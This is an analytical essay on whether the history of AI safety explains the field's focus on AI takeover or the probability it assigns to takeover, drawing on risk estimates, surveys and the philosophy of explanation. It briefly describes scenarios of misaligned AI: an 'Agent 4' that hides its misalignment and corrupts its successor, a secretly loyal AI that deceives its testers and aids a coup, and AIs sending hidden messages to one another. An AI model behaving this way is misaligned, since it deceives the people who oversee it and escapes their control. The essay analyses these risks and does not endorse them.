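# Whether a debunking story explains the relative weight or the absolute level of AI takeover risk

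## The debunking charge and the estimates it is aimed at

AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophes. The field began with the danger that such systems would seize power from humans, and the people who joined it were suited to work on that danger. Some critics infer from this that the field's estimates of the probability of takeover are too high.

Even if the critics are right about the history, they may be wrong about the estimates. Formal work on the subject did begin in the 2000s with takeover-like problems. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a scholarly history, centres its account of those years on Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, and on the practice of modelling AI systems as rational agents. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* recounts how the ideas then spread through web forums, career advice, forecasting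 and prize competitions. But who joined the field twenty years ago doesn't settle whether AI systems will one day seize power, which depends on how companies train them, what the systems can do and how well humans can control them. What the history can show about the estimates depends first on what they are estimates of.

### Takeover, misuse and power concentration

A takeover happens when misaligned AI systems seize effectively all power from humans, against their developers' intentions. A system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers did not mean it to have. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* uses a similar definition, which excludes AIs that some human group controls and AIs that gain their power by trading with humans and largely keep their side of the deals. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's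 board, gave a more concrete description in a November 2026 lecture in Toronto, reported in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026). He said that after a takeover, AI systems would be in charge on Earth as humans are today, and a person who wanted to stop them would have about as much success as one person trying to stop the US military.

*It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), an essay on how the arrival of human-level AI could go badly, summarises one scenario from the well-known forecast AI 2027. In it, a company uses each generation of its AI to build and align the next. One generation, Agent 4, is badly misaligned, hides it, and ensures that its successor is even more misaligned. The company then depends on systems that no longer serve its interests.

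Misuse means that people deliberately use AI to cause a catastrophe. For example, a handful of people who want to start a pandemic might be able to get the materials and equipment but lack the expertise, which an AI model then supplies. The same essay describes biological weapons as potentially the most "information-bottlenecked" of the weapons of mass destruction, which is why this case worries people more than a home-made nuclear bomb. Because the model is doing what its users ask, a perfectly obedient system would be no safer and might be more dangerous.

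Power concentration means that a small group of people uses AI to gain lasting control over everyone else. The career advice organisation 80,000 Hours illustrates this in its problem profile *Extreme power concentration* with an invented company, Apex AI. In 2029 Apex builds an AI that does AI research as well as human scientists can. The US government, afraid of China, puts all American AI development under one council. Apex holds three of the council's nine seats and supplies its security systems and AI advisers. By 2035 the executives of Apex and a second company can steer every major decision, because they control the systems that carry nearly everything anyone reads or hears. People outside the small group no longer have a say, although the scenario doesn't require anyone to die.

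These categories are not sharply separated, as the example of an AI secretly loyal to one person shows. 80,000 Hours compare such a system to a human spy, because it appears to behave as intended while it furthers someone else's ends. It might pass its loyalty on to later generations of AI until armed forces rely on them, and its master could then stage a coup. To almost everyone at the company that built it, this would look like a takeover, because the system deceives its testers, works against the purposes they gave it and helps to seize power. But a human gives the orders, so it counts as power concentration under Redwood Research's exclusion for AIs under human control. It would become a takeover if the system stopped obeying its master after the coup succeeded.

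Precautions can also address both dangers. Audits that look for hidden objectives in a model would help whether a person or a training accident put the objective there. Some bad outcomes may fit none of the three definitions. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* treats its families of scenarios as overlapping and adds one called "hot mess", in which many factors combine and no single cause stands out. Its author guesses that if advanced AI turns out badly, it will be in this way.

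### What a published estimate is

A published risk estimate is a personal probability, meaning a number for how strongly someone expects a defined event to happen by a certain date. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. The same article quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as giving a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Unlike Hubinger's estimate, Amodei's has no defined event or date, so it is hard to say what would prove it too high.

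Someone who puts the risk of AI takeover at 10% is about as confident of it as of drawing the one black ball from a bag of ten. Unlike an insurer's estimate of fire risk, this number can't be based on a count of past cases, so it has to come from arguments, comparisons and judgement. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, puts the risk at 10% to 20% and also says that anyone who offers such numbers is giving a "gut feeling", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*. Inside the AI companies, a figure of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. Because these estimates rest on judgement, critics can fairly ask what shaped that judgement.

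Many estimates also carry a condition that is easily left out when people repeat them. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel 2026), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Christiano put the risk of takeover over the next year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and said it would be significantly higher if developers pressed ahead without precautions that slow them down. In the Toronto lectures of the same month, he called takeover within three years "something like a coin flip". That figure assumed that development continues as fast as possible, and Wells reports Christiano's hope that governments will slow development and make the true figure lower. The two estimates don't conflict, because they cover different periods and rest on different assumptions about what people will do.

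The largest differences between estimates can come from the choice of event. In 2023 Christiano published probabilities for several bad outcomes, and *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* reproduces them. He used "powerful AI" to mean AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete.

| Event | Probability | What makes up the figure |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% from systems that humans build; 7% from later systems that AI builds |
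| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of takeover; 9% for other reasons, such as more destructive war or terrorism |
| Humanity irreversibly spoils its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% from takeover; 9% from mass death without takeover; 15% from other mistakes, such as a permanent dystopia |

So the same person, on the same day, could have answered "20%", "22%" or "46%" when asked how likely AI is to end in disaster. The 20% and 22% are close only by coincidence, since almost half of the 20% has nothing to do with takeover. The widest category is also less clear than it looks. A commenter on the page objected that a dictatorship that lasts for a thousand years and then ends is neither a good future nor an irreversibly bad one.

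Extinction is a narrower event still. Redwood Research guess that, if a takeover happens, the chance of literal human extinction is around 25%, and that about half of the people then alive would die in expectation. With a 20% chance of takeover, that guess implies a 5% risk of extinction from takeover (0.20 × 0.25). The 25% is based mostly on how little the AIs would lose by keeping humans alive. Doing so would probably delay their industrial expansion by less than a month, and would use well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach, so even a very slight concern for humans might be enough to spare them. A commenter on the notes put the chance that the AIs would have even that slight concern at no more than 10% to 15%. Anyone who agrees will get a much higher extinction risk from the same probability of takeover.

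The popular figure "p(doom)" is the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Some people use it to mean extinction, and others the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control, as Axios notes. It can also cover several causes, from terrorists with AI-designed weapons to systems that escape human control. A p(doom) of 20% might therefore include a takeover probability of 18% or of 4%. A critic who charges that the field has inflated the risk of takeover is disputing the takeover part, and needs to know how large that part is.

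### Debunking stories and defeaters

A debunking story explains how people came to hold a belief without appealing to the belief's truth or to the evidence for it. Suppose a woman is convinced that the bridge near her house will collapse within ten years. She then learns that a pill she took last week makes people believe this about the next bridge they cross. The pill would completely explain her conviction whether the bridge was rusting through or brand new.

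In philosophy, a defeater is information that takes away the justification for a belief. An undercutting defeater removes the support for a belief without supporting its opposite, while a rebutting defeater is evidence that the belief is false. The news about the pill is undercutting because the woman has lost her reason to expect a collapse but has learned nothing about the steel. If engineers inspected the bridge and found it sound, their report would be rebutting.

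Once she learns about the pill, she has to rely on whatever else she knows. If she knows only that few bridges collapse, she should lower her estimate a long way. The news about the pill removes her basis for the old estimate, but the record of other bridges is her reason for a lower one. If she had read a report of deep cracks in the piers before she took the pill, she has independent support, meaning reasons that don't depend on the pill, and her estimate may hardly move. AI takeover has no long record of similar cases to rely on, so a critic who wants to lower the estimate has to say what it should fall to, and why.

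Pills explain everything about the belief, but upbringing is a more typical example. Take a man whose parents were both dentists and who thinks about tooth decay far more than about heart disease. His childhood explains why teeth come to his mind first. He also believes that a child who drinks cola every day will probably get cavities, and he may have good evidence for this, which his parents happened to show him. A childhood can fully explain what a person notices without adequately explaining why he holds a particular belief about it.

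The story about AI safety resembles the dentists' son more than the pill. It is, at most, an undercutting defeater, since the talents and reading habits of the field's founders are not evidence that AI systems will stay under control. A rebutting reason has to come from the systems themselves, and *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* offers one. The paper argues that when current models fail, the failure is usually related to the task. A model may follow the letter of an instruction and miss the point, for example, but it generally does not pretend to do the task while pursuing an unrelated goal of its own. According to the paper, that would make takeover less likely, because developers could still trust AI systems to monitor one another. The argument could be wrong, and the paper grants that scheming may emerge in more capable models, but evidence about AI can confirm or refute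 it. A separate philosophical literature addresses how strong a debunking story has to be before it should move an estimate at all.

### The two charges

The critics' inference runs together two complaints that call for different evidence.

The complaint that takeover gets too much weight compared with other risks is about proportion. Judging it requires comparing takeover with misuse and power concentration on how likely each is, how bad it would be, and how much work people already do on it. A person can accept the complaint without changing their estimate of the probability of takeover. 80,000 Hours comes close to this position. It ranks takeover by power-seeking AI as the most pressing problem, but also holds that power concentration deserves much more effort than it gets from the few dozen people 80,000 Hours knows of who work on it.

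The complaint "Takeover is less probable than they say" is about the absolute level of risk. Judging it requires estimating how likely AI systems are to seize power by the date in question, and the answer could be 2% or 40% whatever the field thinks about bioweapons or coups.

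## Attention, share of risk and probability: three meanings of "most weight on takeover"

Someone who says that AI safety puts most of its weight on takeover may be talking about attention, how AI risk divides among its causes, or probability. Takeover's attention share is the fraction of the field's discussion, staff or money that goes to it. Its risk share is the probability that an AI catastrophe, if one happens, is a takeover. Its level is the absolute probability of takeover, such as a 20% chance by 2100.

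The field's history is mainly a record of where people put their attention, while the charge of inflated estimates is about the level. To get from one to the other, a critic has to assume that people attend to risks in proportion to how likely they think them, and that anyone who gives takeover most of the risk must also think it likely. But a person can think takeover the likeliest kind of AI catastrophe and still think it improbable, because the level also depends on the total, which is the probability of an AI catastrophe of any kind:

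level = risk share × total

Three invented forecasters show how loosely the level and the risk share can go together.

| Forecaster | Total | Risk share of takeover | Level of takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40% | 75% | 30% |
| Ben | 4% | 75% | 3% |
| Carla | 30% | 10% | 3% |

Ana and Ben agree about which catastrophe to prepare for, so they could work together for years without noticing that Ana thinks takeover is ten times as probable as Ben does. Carla gives takeover the same probability as Ben, but she is far more worried about AI than he is, mostly because of what people might do with it.

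A high level doesn't require a dominant risk share either. Christiano gave a 22% probability to takeover and 46% to an irreversibly spoiled future. If the 46% is taken as the total risk, takeover's risk share is 48% (22 ÷ 46).

The levels for each kind of catastrophe add up to the total risk only when the kinds don't overlap. A forecaster might count a coup by a secretly loyal AI that later turns on its master as both power concentration and takeover. If 60 out of 100 imagined catastrophes involve takeover, 50 involve power concentration and 10 involve both, the risk shares add up to 110%. With a total risk of 20%, the levels would be 12% for takeover and 10% for power concentration, which add up to 22%. A forecaster can avoid this by assigning each catastrophe to one kind, for example according to who holds power at the end.

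### Why attention can rightly differ from risk

An extra worker should go to the problem where they will do the most good, which may not be the most probable catastrophe. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* treats the good done by an extra person or dollar as the product of three factors. Scale is how good it would be to solve the problem, and probability matters only as one part of scale. Solvability is the fraction of the problem that would be solved by doubling the resources devoted to it. Neglectedness depends on how much is already devoted to the problem, since one recruit is a much bigger proportional increase for a group of 50 than for a group of 2,000.

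Suppose takeover has a level of 9% and power concentration a level of 3%, and the two would be equally bad. Suppose also that 2,000 people work on takeover and 50 on power concentration, and that doubling either group would remove a tenth of the risk it works on. Another 2,000 people on takeover would cut that risk by 0.9 percentage points, or 0.00045 points each. Another 50 on power concentration would cut that risk by 0.3 points, or 0.006 points each. The next recruit would do about thirteen times as much good on power concentration as on takeover, although takeover is three times as likely. Someone who believed all this would say takeover gets too much attention, but would have no reason to change the 9%.

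The real imbalance in staff may be about that large. In 2022, 80,000 Hours estimated that about 300 people were working to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. Its *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* cites a 2025 count of 1,100, which covers only organisations that describe their work as AI safety. It estimates that a few thousand people now work on major AI risks of all kinds. By comparison, a few dozen people work on AI-enabled power concentration. As of September 2025, 80,000 Hours knew of one public grant programme on the subject, worth $4 million, though more private money was available.

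William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, gives a similar ratio in a comment on Michelle Hutchinson's essay *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (2026). Adjusting for quality, he guesses that AI safety gets ten to a hundred times as much money and labour as extreme power concentration does from effective altruists, who try to do the most good with limited resources, and longtermists, who give great weight to the far future. If these communities divided their resources by probability alone, they would have to think takeover roughly ten to a hundred times as likely as extreme power concentration. If they put takeover at 20%, they would put power concentration between 0.2% and 2%. MacAskill calls the ratio "out of whack" rather than reading it as a forecast, and thinks the recent interest in power concentration is partly a correction.

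Low attention can also be a considered choice, made for reasons that don't suggest the danger is improbable. 80,000 Hours wants more work on power concentration, but it advises most people to bear the problem in mind rather than work on it directly. Few people have tried anything, so nobody knows what works, and clumsy efforts could backfire. Publicity might give ambitious people ideas, or lead each side to grab power because it expects the others to. Stronger government oversight of AI companies would make it harder for an executive to seize power, but might make it easier for an official.

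Severity is another factor, and people disagree about it even when they agree on the probabilities. Hutchinson notes that human rulers usually have some use for other humans, whereas an AI with alien goals might leave no room for them, and extinction can't be undone. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, takes a different view in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025). He expects future AI systems to live up to human moral standards better, on average, than a randomly selected human. He argues that current models are more patient, honest and selfless than people, although he grants that heavier training for economic output could make later ones less so. MacAskill puts the probability that humanity would survive being disempowered by AI at perhaps 80% or more. He sees AI safety as mostly about who guides the future, which is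 also at stake in power concentration.

These judgements can change priorities a great deal without changing any probability. Davidson has argued that even if a human takeover were only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover, the case for working on it would be strong, because so few people do. By MacAskill's ratio, if the two were equally probable and equally solvable, and work on human takeover had a tenth of the resources, that would exactly offset its being a tenth as bad. If it had a hundredth of the resources, the next dollar would be ten times as useful there as on AI takeover.

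People's choice of work also depends on their skills. 80,000 Hours points out that the most pressing issue may not be the best one for a particular person, because people differ in talent, experience and temperament. A machine learning engineer who thinks a coup more likely than a takeover may still be much more useful looking for hidden objectives in models than drafting constitutional safeguards. The choice also depends on what jobs exist. MacAskill wrote in October 2025 that newer areas lack the fellowships and organisations that make AI safety easy to enter, and that technical safety researchers at some companies could start on about $1 million a year, including equity. People can therefore keep going into work on takeover because of the jobs and salaries available there.

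Worry is a form of attention too. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which more than 4,000 AI researchers answered the open question "What worries you most about AI?" The team found that, contrary to the researchers' public image, existential danger was not their main concern. It presented the answers as a guide to how researchers perceive risk, and said they were not predictions. A researcher who worries most about disinformation, because it is already happening, can still think that AI has a serious chance of ending in disaster. 80,000 Hours reports that in a separate 2023 survey of AI researchers, led by Katja Grace, the median respondent gave a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. The surveys don't contradict each other, because the first measured what researchers worry about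 most and the second measured how likely they think such an outcome is.

### How researchers divided the risk in 2020

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, an older study by Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, asked about risk shares directly. In August 2020 the three wrote to 135 researchers who worked at leading AI safety and governance organisations or independently, and 75 replied. Respondents had to suppose that an existential catastrophe due to AI had happened, and then say how likely each of five scenarios was to have caused it. They could also assign probability to "other scenarios".

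| Scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence | A single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world |
| Influence-seeking AIs | Developers accidentally train many AIs to seek influence; once capable enough, these cause human extinction or take all influence from humans |
| Easy-to-measure goals | AIs pursue what is easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humans permanently lose some influence over the future |
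| War | Developments in AI worsen a war between humans, which becomes an existential catastrophe |
| Misuse | People cause the catastrophe by deliberately misusing AI, outside such a war |

The median answers for the five scenarios were between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20%. Misaligned AI drives the first three scenarios in the table, and the median answer for those three combined was 50%. This is more than the sum of their separate medians because medians, unlike means, don't have to add up. The means for the five scenarios were between 15% and 18%, so three of them add up to about half.

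The 50% is only an approximate measure of takeover's share of the risk. In the scenario of easy-to-measure goals, humans lose only some of their influence, which falls short of a takeover. Some of the "other scenarios" may have been takeovers that the five descriptions didn't fit. The authors also acknowledged problems with overlap between the scenarios, so a respondent who imagined a war that ended in AI control might have been unsure where to put it.

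The superintelligence scenario had received far more attention than the others, although respondents gave it about the same probability, and 69% had lowered their estimate of it since entering the field. Almost all the other scenarios had become prominent only in the previous four years. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett therefore recommended that researchers work out the less familiar scenarios in more detail. This supports the complaint that the field had concentrated too heavily on one story, but two of the neglected scenarios also involved misaligned AI, so much of the correction would have moved effort from one account of AI going out of control to others.

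Individuals also disagreed more than the similar medians suggest. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70% or more, and 89% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least two scenarios. The median respondent rated their confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 (answers picked at random) to 6 (as certain as one is about a fair die). So the even division came from combining the answers, and few people in the field held it as a firm view.

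Even a precise risk share would not have determined the absolute level of risk. A respondent who put the total at 2% and one who put it at 60% could both have attributed half of the risk to misaligned AI, for levels of 1% and 30%. The survey's stated aim was to learn what respondents would blame if something went wrong. Its definition of catastrophe was also very broad, covering any existential catastrophe that different decisions about AI could have avoided, even one in which humanity survived but fell drastically short of its potential.

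A commenter pointed out that if nobody had built advanced AI by 2050 and a nuclear war then destroyed civilisation, the war would count as a catastrophe due to AI under this definition, so long as a well-behaved AI would have prevented it. The authors replied that they had intended this but should have explained it, and guessed that few respondents had thought of it. A definition this wide makes the total risk larger and takeover's share of it smaller, without making takeover any less likely.

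### The 2026 Summit survey

More recent evidence about priorities comes from the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting that the Centre for Effective Altruism runs for leaders in the field. Its organisers surveyed attendees in February 2026, and 59 agreed to have their answers published. The median respondent put the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100" at 25%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and the mean was higher, at 34%, because nine respondents chose 70% or more.

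Respondents also rated whether the existential risk community should put more or fewer resources into various areas "on the current margin", from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"). AI-enabled human takeover, such as a permanent authoritarian state, scored highest, at +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more resources for it. Work on making the long-run future better, beyond ensuring survival, scored +0.51. Misaligned AI takeover scored −0.14.

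The organisers didn't ask how probable a misaligned takeover was, or what share of the risk it made up, so these results don't show whether the field has changed its mind about takeover. The question behind the 25% doesn't mention AI. One respondent explained that most of their probability came from effects such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Another put extinction below 10% but thought there was a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not make the future bad. A third wouldn't count an outcome as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence, even with no humans of today's kind around. A respondent who gave the median answer could have put the probability of takeover at 5% or 20%.

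The respondents' comments on resources were often about who else was doing the work. One wanted the community to put less of its effort into AI-enabled bioterrorism, because national security agencies were likely to handle it, and more into authoritarian takeover, because those agencies might cause it. Another thought all the listed problems deserved far more support and had rated the most neglected ones higher. We can infer little from such answers about how likely the respondents thought any of the outcomes were.

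The average for misaligned takeover also combines opposing views from people with different timelines for artificial general intelligence (AGI). The organisers defined AGI as AI able to fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, and asked when there would be a 50% chance of it. Respondents who answered 2032 or earlier leaned towards more resources for misaligned takeover, and those who answered later leaned substantially towards fewer. This could partly reflect different views of the level of takeover risk, since people who expected AGI sooner also tended to give higher figures for extinction or disempowerment. But the correlation was weak (r = −0.25), and timelines can affect priorities in other ways. MacAskill argues that work on problems other than takeover pays off more if AGI takes longer to arrive. Separating these explanations would require respondents' takeover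 probabilities, which nobody collected.

In the comments beneath the results, one commenter argued that the organisers had invited people partly for their agreement with a particular cluster of ideas, circulated memos by prominent members that promoted work on AI-enabled human takeover, polled the attendees, then presented the result as agreement among the field's leaders. He guessed that the cluster accounted for perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. He also found the question about the margin ambiguous. Some respondents may have imagined a growing budget and asked for more of everything, while others may have imagined a fixed one, in which more for human takeover means less for something else.

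The organiser accepted that an event about existential risk would attract people with such views, and that some talks and popular memos had stressed human takeover. But he thought this had affected the answers less than the critic implied. Soon after the memo platform opened, the organisers began ranking memos by attendees' votes, and some that they had highlighted did less well. He had already heard disagreements about resources in the field, and these partly motivated the survey. He thought many people had probably answered before reading the memos, though he didn't have the full data. Another commenter replied that the organiser had missed part of the point, since several schools of thought also care about existential risk, including campaigners for a pause in AI development and academic machine learning researchers. An attendee estimated that about two and a half of the five schools on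 that commenter's list had been decently represented.

The ambiguity about the margin most weakens the −0.14 result. Anyone who imagined a fixed budget and wanted more for human takeover had to give something else a lower score, and misaligned takeover was an obvious candidate because it already had the most resources. The gap of 0.92 points between human and misaligned takeover is better evidence, because a higher score for human takeover meant that the balance should shift towards it, whichever budget a respondent had in mind. The doubts about invitations and memos are harder to dismiss, and they limit the result to the people who attended. Yet even if the memos had changed every attendee's mind, the change would have been in their views about where to send people and money.

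MacAskill ran his own poll at the same meeting. He asked respondents to imagine placing a highly capable person who could work productively on anything, which removes differences in skill from the comparison. Power concentration came first, misaligned power-seeking AI second and biological risk fifth. Only 16 people answered, as he stressed, and they came from the same group of attendees, so the poll adds little independent support. It does show how close the top two can be, since a group that put power concentration first still ranked misaligned AI above seven other areas.

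### High estimates of takeover alongside other priorities

A shift in priorities can come from a change in almost any of these quantities. Hutchinson describes such a shift among longtermists, from extinction towards outcomes such as extreme power concentration, and looks for developments that would justify it. One is that alignment seems more promising than some people expected, because language models turned out to understand vague human instructions fairly well. That is a reason to lower the estimated probability of takeover. Another is that more people now work on alignment, so an extra person may add less. This affects how much attention takeover should get, but not its probability. She also thinks that the US government has become less respectful of the separation of powers. If so, power concentration is more likely, and takeover's share of the risk falls even if its probability stays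 the same.

Hutchinson then lists influences that could have changed people's views without giving them good reasons. Turmoil on OpenAI's board made the ambitions of AI executives vivid. American politics became more tribal. Power concentration is also easier to explain to new allies than extinction, which gives people an incentive to emphasise it. She worries that she too is partly deferring to the "general zeitgeist". Her account is a debunking story about the new emphasis on human power, like the critics' story about the old emphasis on takeover. If such stories were enough to discredit a probability, hers would also count against high estimates of power concentration.

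Davidson distinguishes between these quantities in his public statements. In 2023 he told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he had spent a morning the year before working out his probabilities and had put AI takeover by 2070 at a little above 10%. He said his estimate would be close to 20% if he repeated the exercise. He had come to think that developers were more likely to build takeover-capable AI by 2070, and that they were likely to do so within 20 years, which left less time to prepare.

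In 2025 he introduced a report on AI-enabled coups, which he called comparable in importance to AI takeover but much more neglected. He described the two threats as having similar mechanisms and overlapping remedies, and didn't present the report as a retreat from his earlier concern. He suggested that people could make takeover scenarios more concrete by first working through coup scenarios in detail. In that statement he gave no probability for either event, and "importance" includes how bad the outcome would be, which he thinks might be worse when a human is in charge. He may also have changed his 20% estimate in the meantime, but the case for more work on coups didn't require him to lower it.

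MacAskill presents the same combination as fairly common. In October 2025 he argued that effective altruists should put much more effort into problems such as AI-enabled coups, the character and welfare of AI systems, and the governance of space. He thinks the problems AGI raises beyond technical alignment and biological risk are, taken together, at least as important as those two. He acknowledges being unusually drawn to this work, but reports talking to a number of people who put the risk of takeover a lot higher than he does and who agree, to varying degrees, that these other areas matter. This is one person's account of private conversations, without numbers, so it can't establish how common the combination is.

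MacAskill also concedes that his main arguments might seem very weak to someone who thinks takeover is very likely, since reducing that risk would be essentially all that matters to them. Someone who puts the probability at 90% has little reason to plan for the governance of space. At 10% or 20%, the neglect and severity of each problem, and a person's skills, can matter much more in deciding what the next person should work on. A person's probability of takeover can therefore shape their priorities, but it is much harder to infer the probability from the priorities.

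## Why takeover rather than misuse, and why this probability rather than a lower one

The critics' story about AI safety answers a "why" question, and such questions are often ambiguous. The best-known example comes from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel's *Forms of Explanation* (1981). A priest asks the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robs banks, and Sutton replies, "That's where the money is." The priest wants to know why Sutton robs banks rather than living honestly, but Sutton explains why he robs banks rather than other places.

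Sutton may never have said the line. TidBITS's *The Story of a Mistaken Attribution* (1999), a correction in a computing newsletter, relays a report that he disowned it in his second book and wrote that he robbed banks for the thrill. The thrill would have answered the priest's question about why he robbed at all, but it wouldn't explain why he chose banks over bakeries.

### Contrastive explanation

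A contrastive explanation gives the reason one thing happened rather than another, and the contrast is the alternative that didn't happen. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen discusses the question "Why did Adam eat the apple?" in *The Pragmatics of Explanation*, a chapter of his book *The Scientific Image* (1980). "Because he was hungry" is a good answer if the question means "Why did he eat it rather than give it back to Eve?", but not if it means "Why the apple rather than some other fruit?", since a pear would have satisfied his hunger too. Van Fraassen calls the set of alternatives the contrast class. The wording of a question rarely specifies it, so people have to work it out from the context.

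In *Making a Difference*, Lipton proposes that an explanation of why one thing happened rather than another should cite a cause of the first that has no counterpart in the case of the second. If Smith has paresis, a brain disease that untreated syphilis can cause, and Jones doesn't, Smith's syphilis explains why he rather than Jones fell ill only if Jones didn't have syphilis too. Similarly, an invitation from Monash University explains why the philosopher David Lewis went there rather than to Oxford only if Oxford didn't also invite him.

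The same cause can pass this test for one contrast and fail it for another. A drought may explain why India had a famine this year rather than last year, but not why India had one when other countries with the same drought didn't. The Indian government's failure to store enough food might explain that. Lipton concedes that his test is too simple as it stands, partly because real cases usually differ in several ways at once.

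When someone asks a "why" question, listeners often have to guess which alternative the speaker has in mind. In *Why Someone Asked 'Why'* (2026), Besch and Gerstenberg showed people short scenes that ended in an event, such as Sally opening a window. One group chose what someone asking "Why did Sally open the window?" meant: why Sally rather than Frank, why she didn't leave it shut, or why she didn't turn on the air conditioning instead. Their choices correlated more strongly with what another group thought could have happened instead (r = 0.82) than with what people expected before they knew the outcome (r = 0.58).

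People may interpret "Why is the field so worried about takeover?" differently depending on what they expected. Someone who expected the field to study bioweapons may hear a question about why it prioritizes takeover, while someone who thinks the probability of takeover is 2% may hear a question about why the field's estimate is higher. People can then easily mistake a good answer to the first question for an answer to the second.

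### The founding story

One common explanation of the field's focus is historical. Yudkowsky and Bostrom did more than anyone else to develop and popularise the worry about misaligned AI, and the catastrophe they described was a takeover by a hostile superintelligence. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined a small team taking some new insights into its basement and building an AI that can reprogram itself and then improves too quickly for anyone to stop it.

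The AI researcher Ben Garfinkel (not the philosopher Alan Garfinkel) recounts this debate in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022). He had examined the field's early arguments at length in an interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris 2020). He observes that early presentations of the danger often began by arguing for a fast takeoff, meaning a sudden jump in what AI can do, and based the rest of their case on it.

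A fast takeoff gives people little opportunity to misuse AI. Before the breakthrough, AI hardly affects the world, so a terrorist or would-be dictator has nothing very powerful to misuse. Soon afterwards, nobody can control the system. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* identifies a related assumption in the classic analyses, that an AI could take over the world very easily and in many different ways.

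Other scenarios became prominent only in the late 2010s, according to Clarke, Carlier and Schuett. By then the field had its own institutes, and newcomers learnt its recommended reading and research problems.

The early focus seems to have lasted. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, an interviewer asked 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024 how AI was most likely to cause an existential catastrophe. Takeover by misaligned AI was the most common answer. Seven accepted that story to some degree, two explicitly rejected it, and others emphasised dangers such as extreme inequality or the collapse of human institutions. Nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky helped to found, took part, so the interest in takeover extended beyond his colleagues. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) lists bias, misinformation and privacy among the topics that people have historically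 treated as more marginal.

### The comparative-advantage story

Another explanation is that people in AI safety worked on what they were good at. The field attracted mathematicians, programmers and machine learning researchers. Alignment looked like a technical problem, and hardly anyone else was working on it. Preventing coups takes lawyers, soldiers and political scientists. Governments already had agencies and treaties to deal with biological and nuclear weapons. If this is right, the field's focus was a reasonable division of labour.

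David Krueger, a machine learning researcher, gives this some support in his talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*. He wanted much more technical work in support of governance, and he thought that AI ethics researchers had relevant expertise and that nobody in the safety community really understood their field. A community with that gap would have had less to offer on coups than on methods for training AI.

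But a lack of expertise can cause neglect even if nobody decided on a division of labour. Some experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* counted the field's past neglect of policy among its mistakes, along with insularity and too much theory.

The story also has trouble with Lipton's test. Technical skill explains why people worked on takeover rather than misuse only if it is less useful against misuse. In his talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Richard Ngo, who had researched the question at OpenAI, argued that much of the technical work is the same:

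- Monitoring what an AI does takes much of the same infrastructure as monitoring what its users do.
- Finding a model that would turn against its developers in certain circumstances is like finding a backdoor that someone has planted in it.
- Stopping one AI from sending another a hidden message that makes it misbehave is like stopping a jailbreak, in which a person finds words that get a model to break its rules.

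If Ngo is right, an engineer choosing whether to work on takeover or misuse is like Lewis with invitations from both universities. Comparative advantage can still explain why the field neglected coups and arms control, but not why it neglected the technical side of misuse, which the founding story explains better. The overlap between takeover and misuse also matters more for recent years than for 2010, when there were no powerful chatbots to jailbreak.

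Ngo would go further and drop the distinction between misuse and misalignment. He proposes talking instead about "misaligned coalitions", groups of humans and AIs that try to seize power illegitimately, whoever is in charge. Many catastrophes would then count as both takeover and misuse, so the question "Why takeover rather than misuse?" would matter much less. People would still have to estimate how likely such a coalition is to succeed.

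### Four questions for each story

Both stories could be true, but they don't answer all of the questions that people ask about the field.

| Question | What an answer has to cite |
|---|---|
| Why does the field work on takeover rather than misuse? | Something that drew people and money to takeover, and drew them less to misuse |
| Why do members give takeover a larger risk share than misuse? | Something that makes takeover seem the likelier catastrophe |
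| Why do they say 25% rather than 2%? | Something that raises their estimate and is absent where people say 2% |
| Why is takeover likely, or unlikely? | Facts about AI systems, their developers and the means of controlling them |

Together, the two stories explain well why the field works on takeover. The founders supplied a scenario with little room for misuse, and the people who joined had the skills to work on it but not on most of the alternatives.

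The comparative-advantage story explains what members work on, but it doesn't by itself explain the risk share they believe in. A plumber may spend her days on leaks because she can mend them, without thinking that leaks destroy more houses than fires do. To explain members' beliefs, the story needs a further assumption, perhaps that people like to think their own work matters most.

The founding story comes closer, because the founders argued that a hostile superintelligence was likely. But researchers in the 2020 survey gave that scenario about the same share of the risk as each of the less studied ones. If the founders' early lead affected these shares, it may have affected the share for misaligned AI in general, which was about half.

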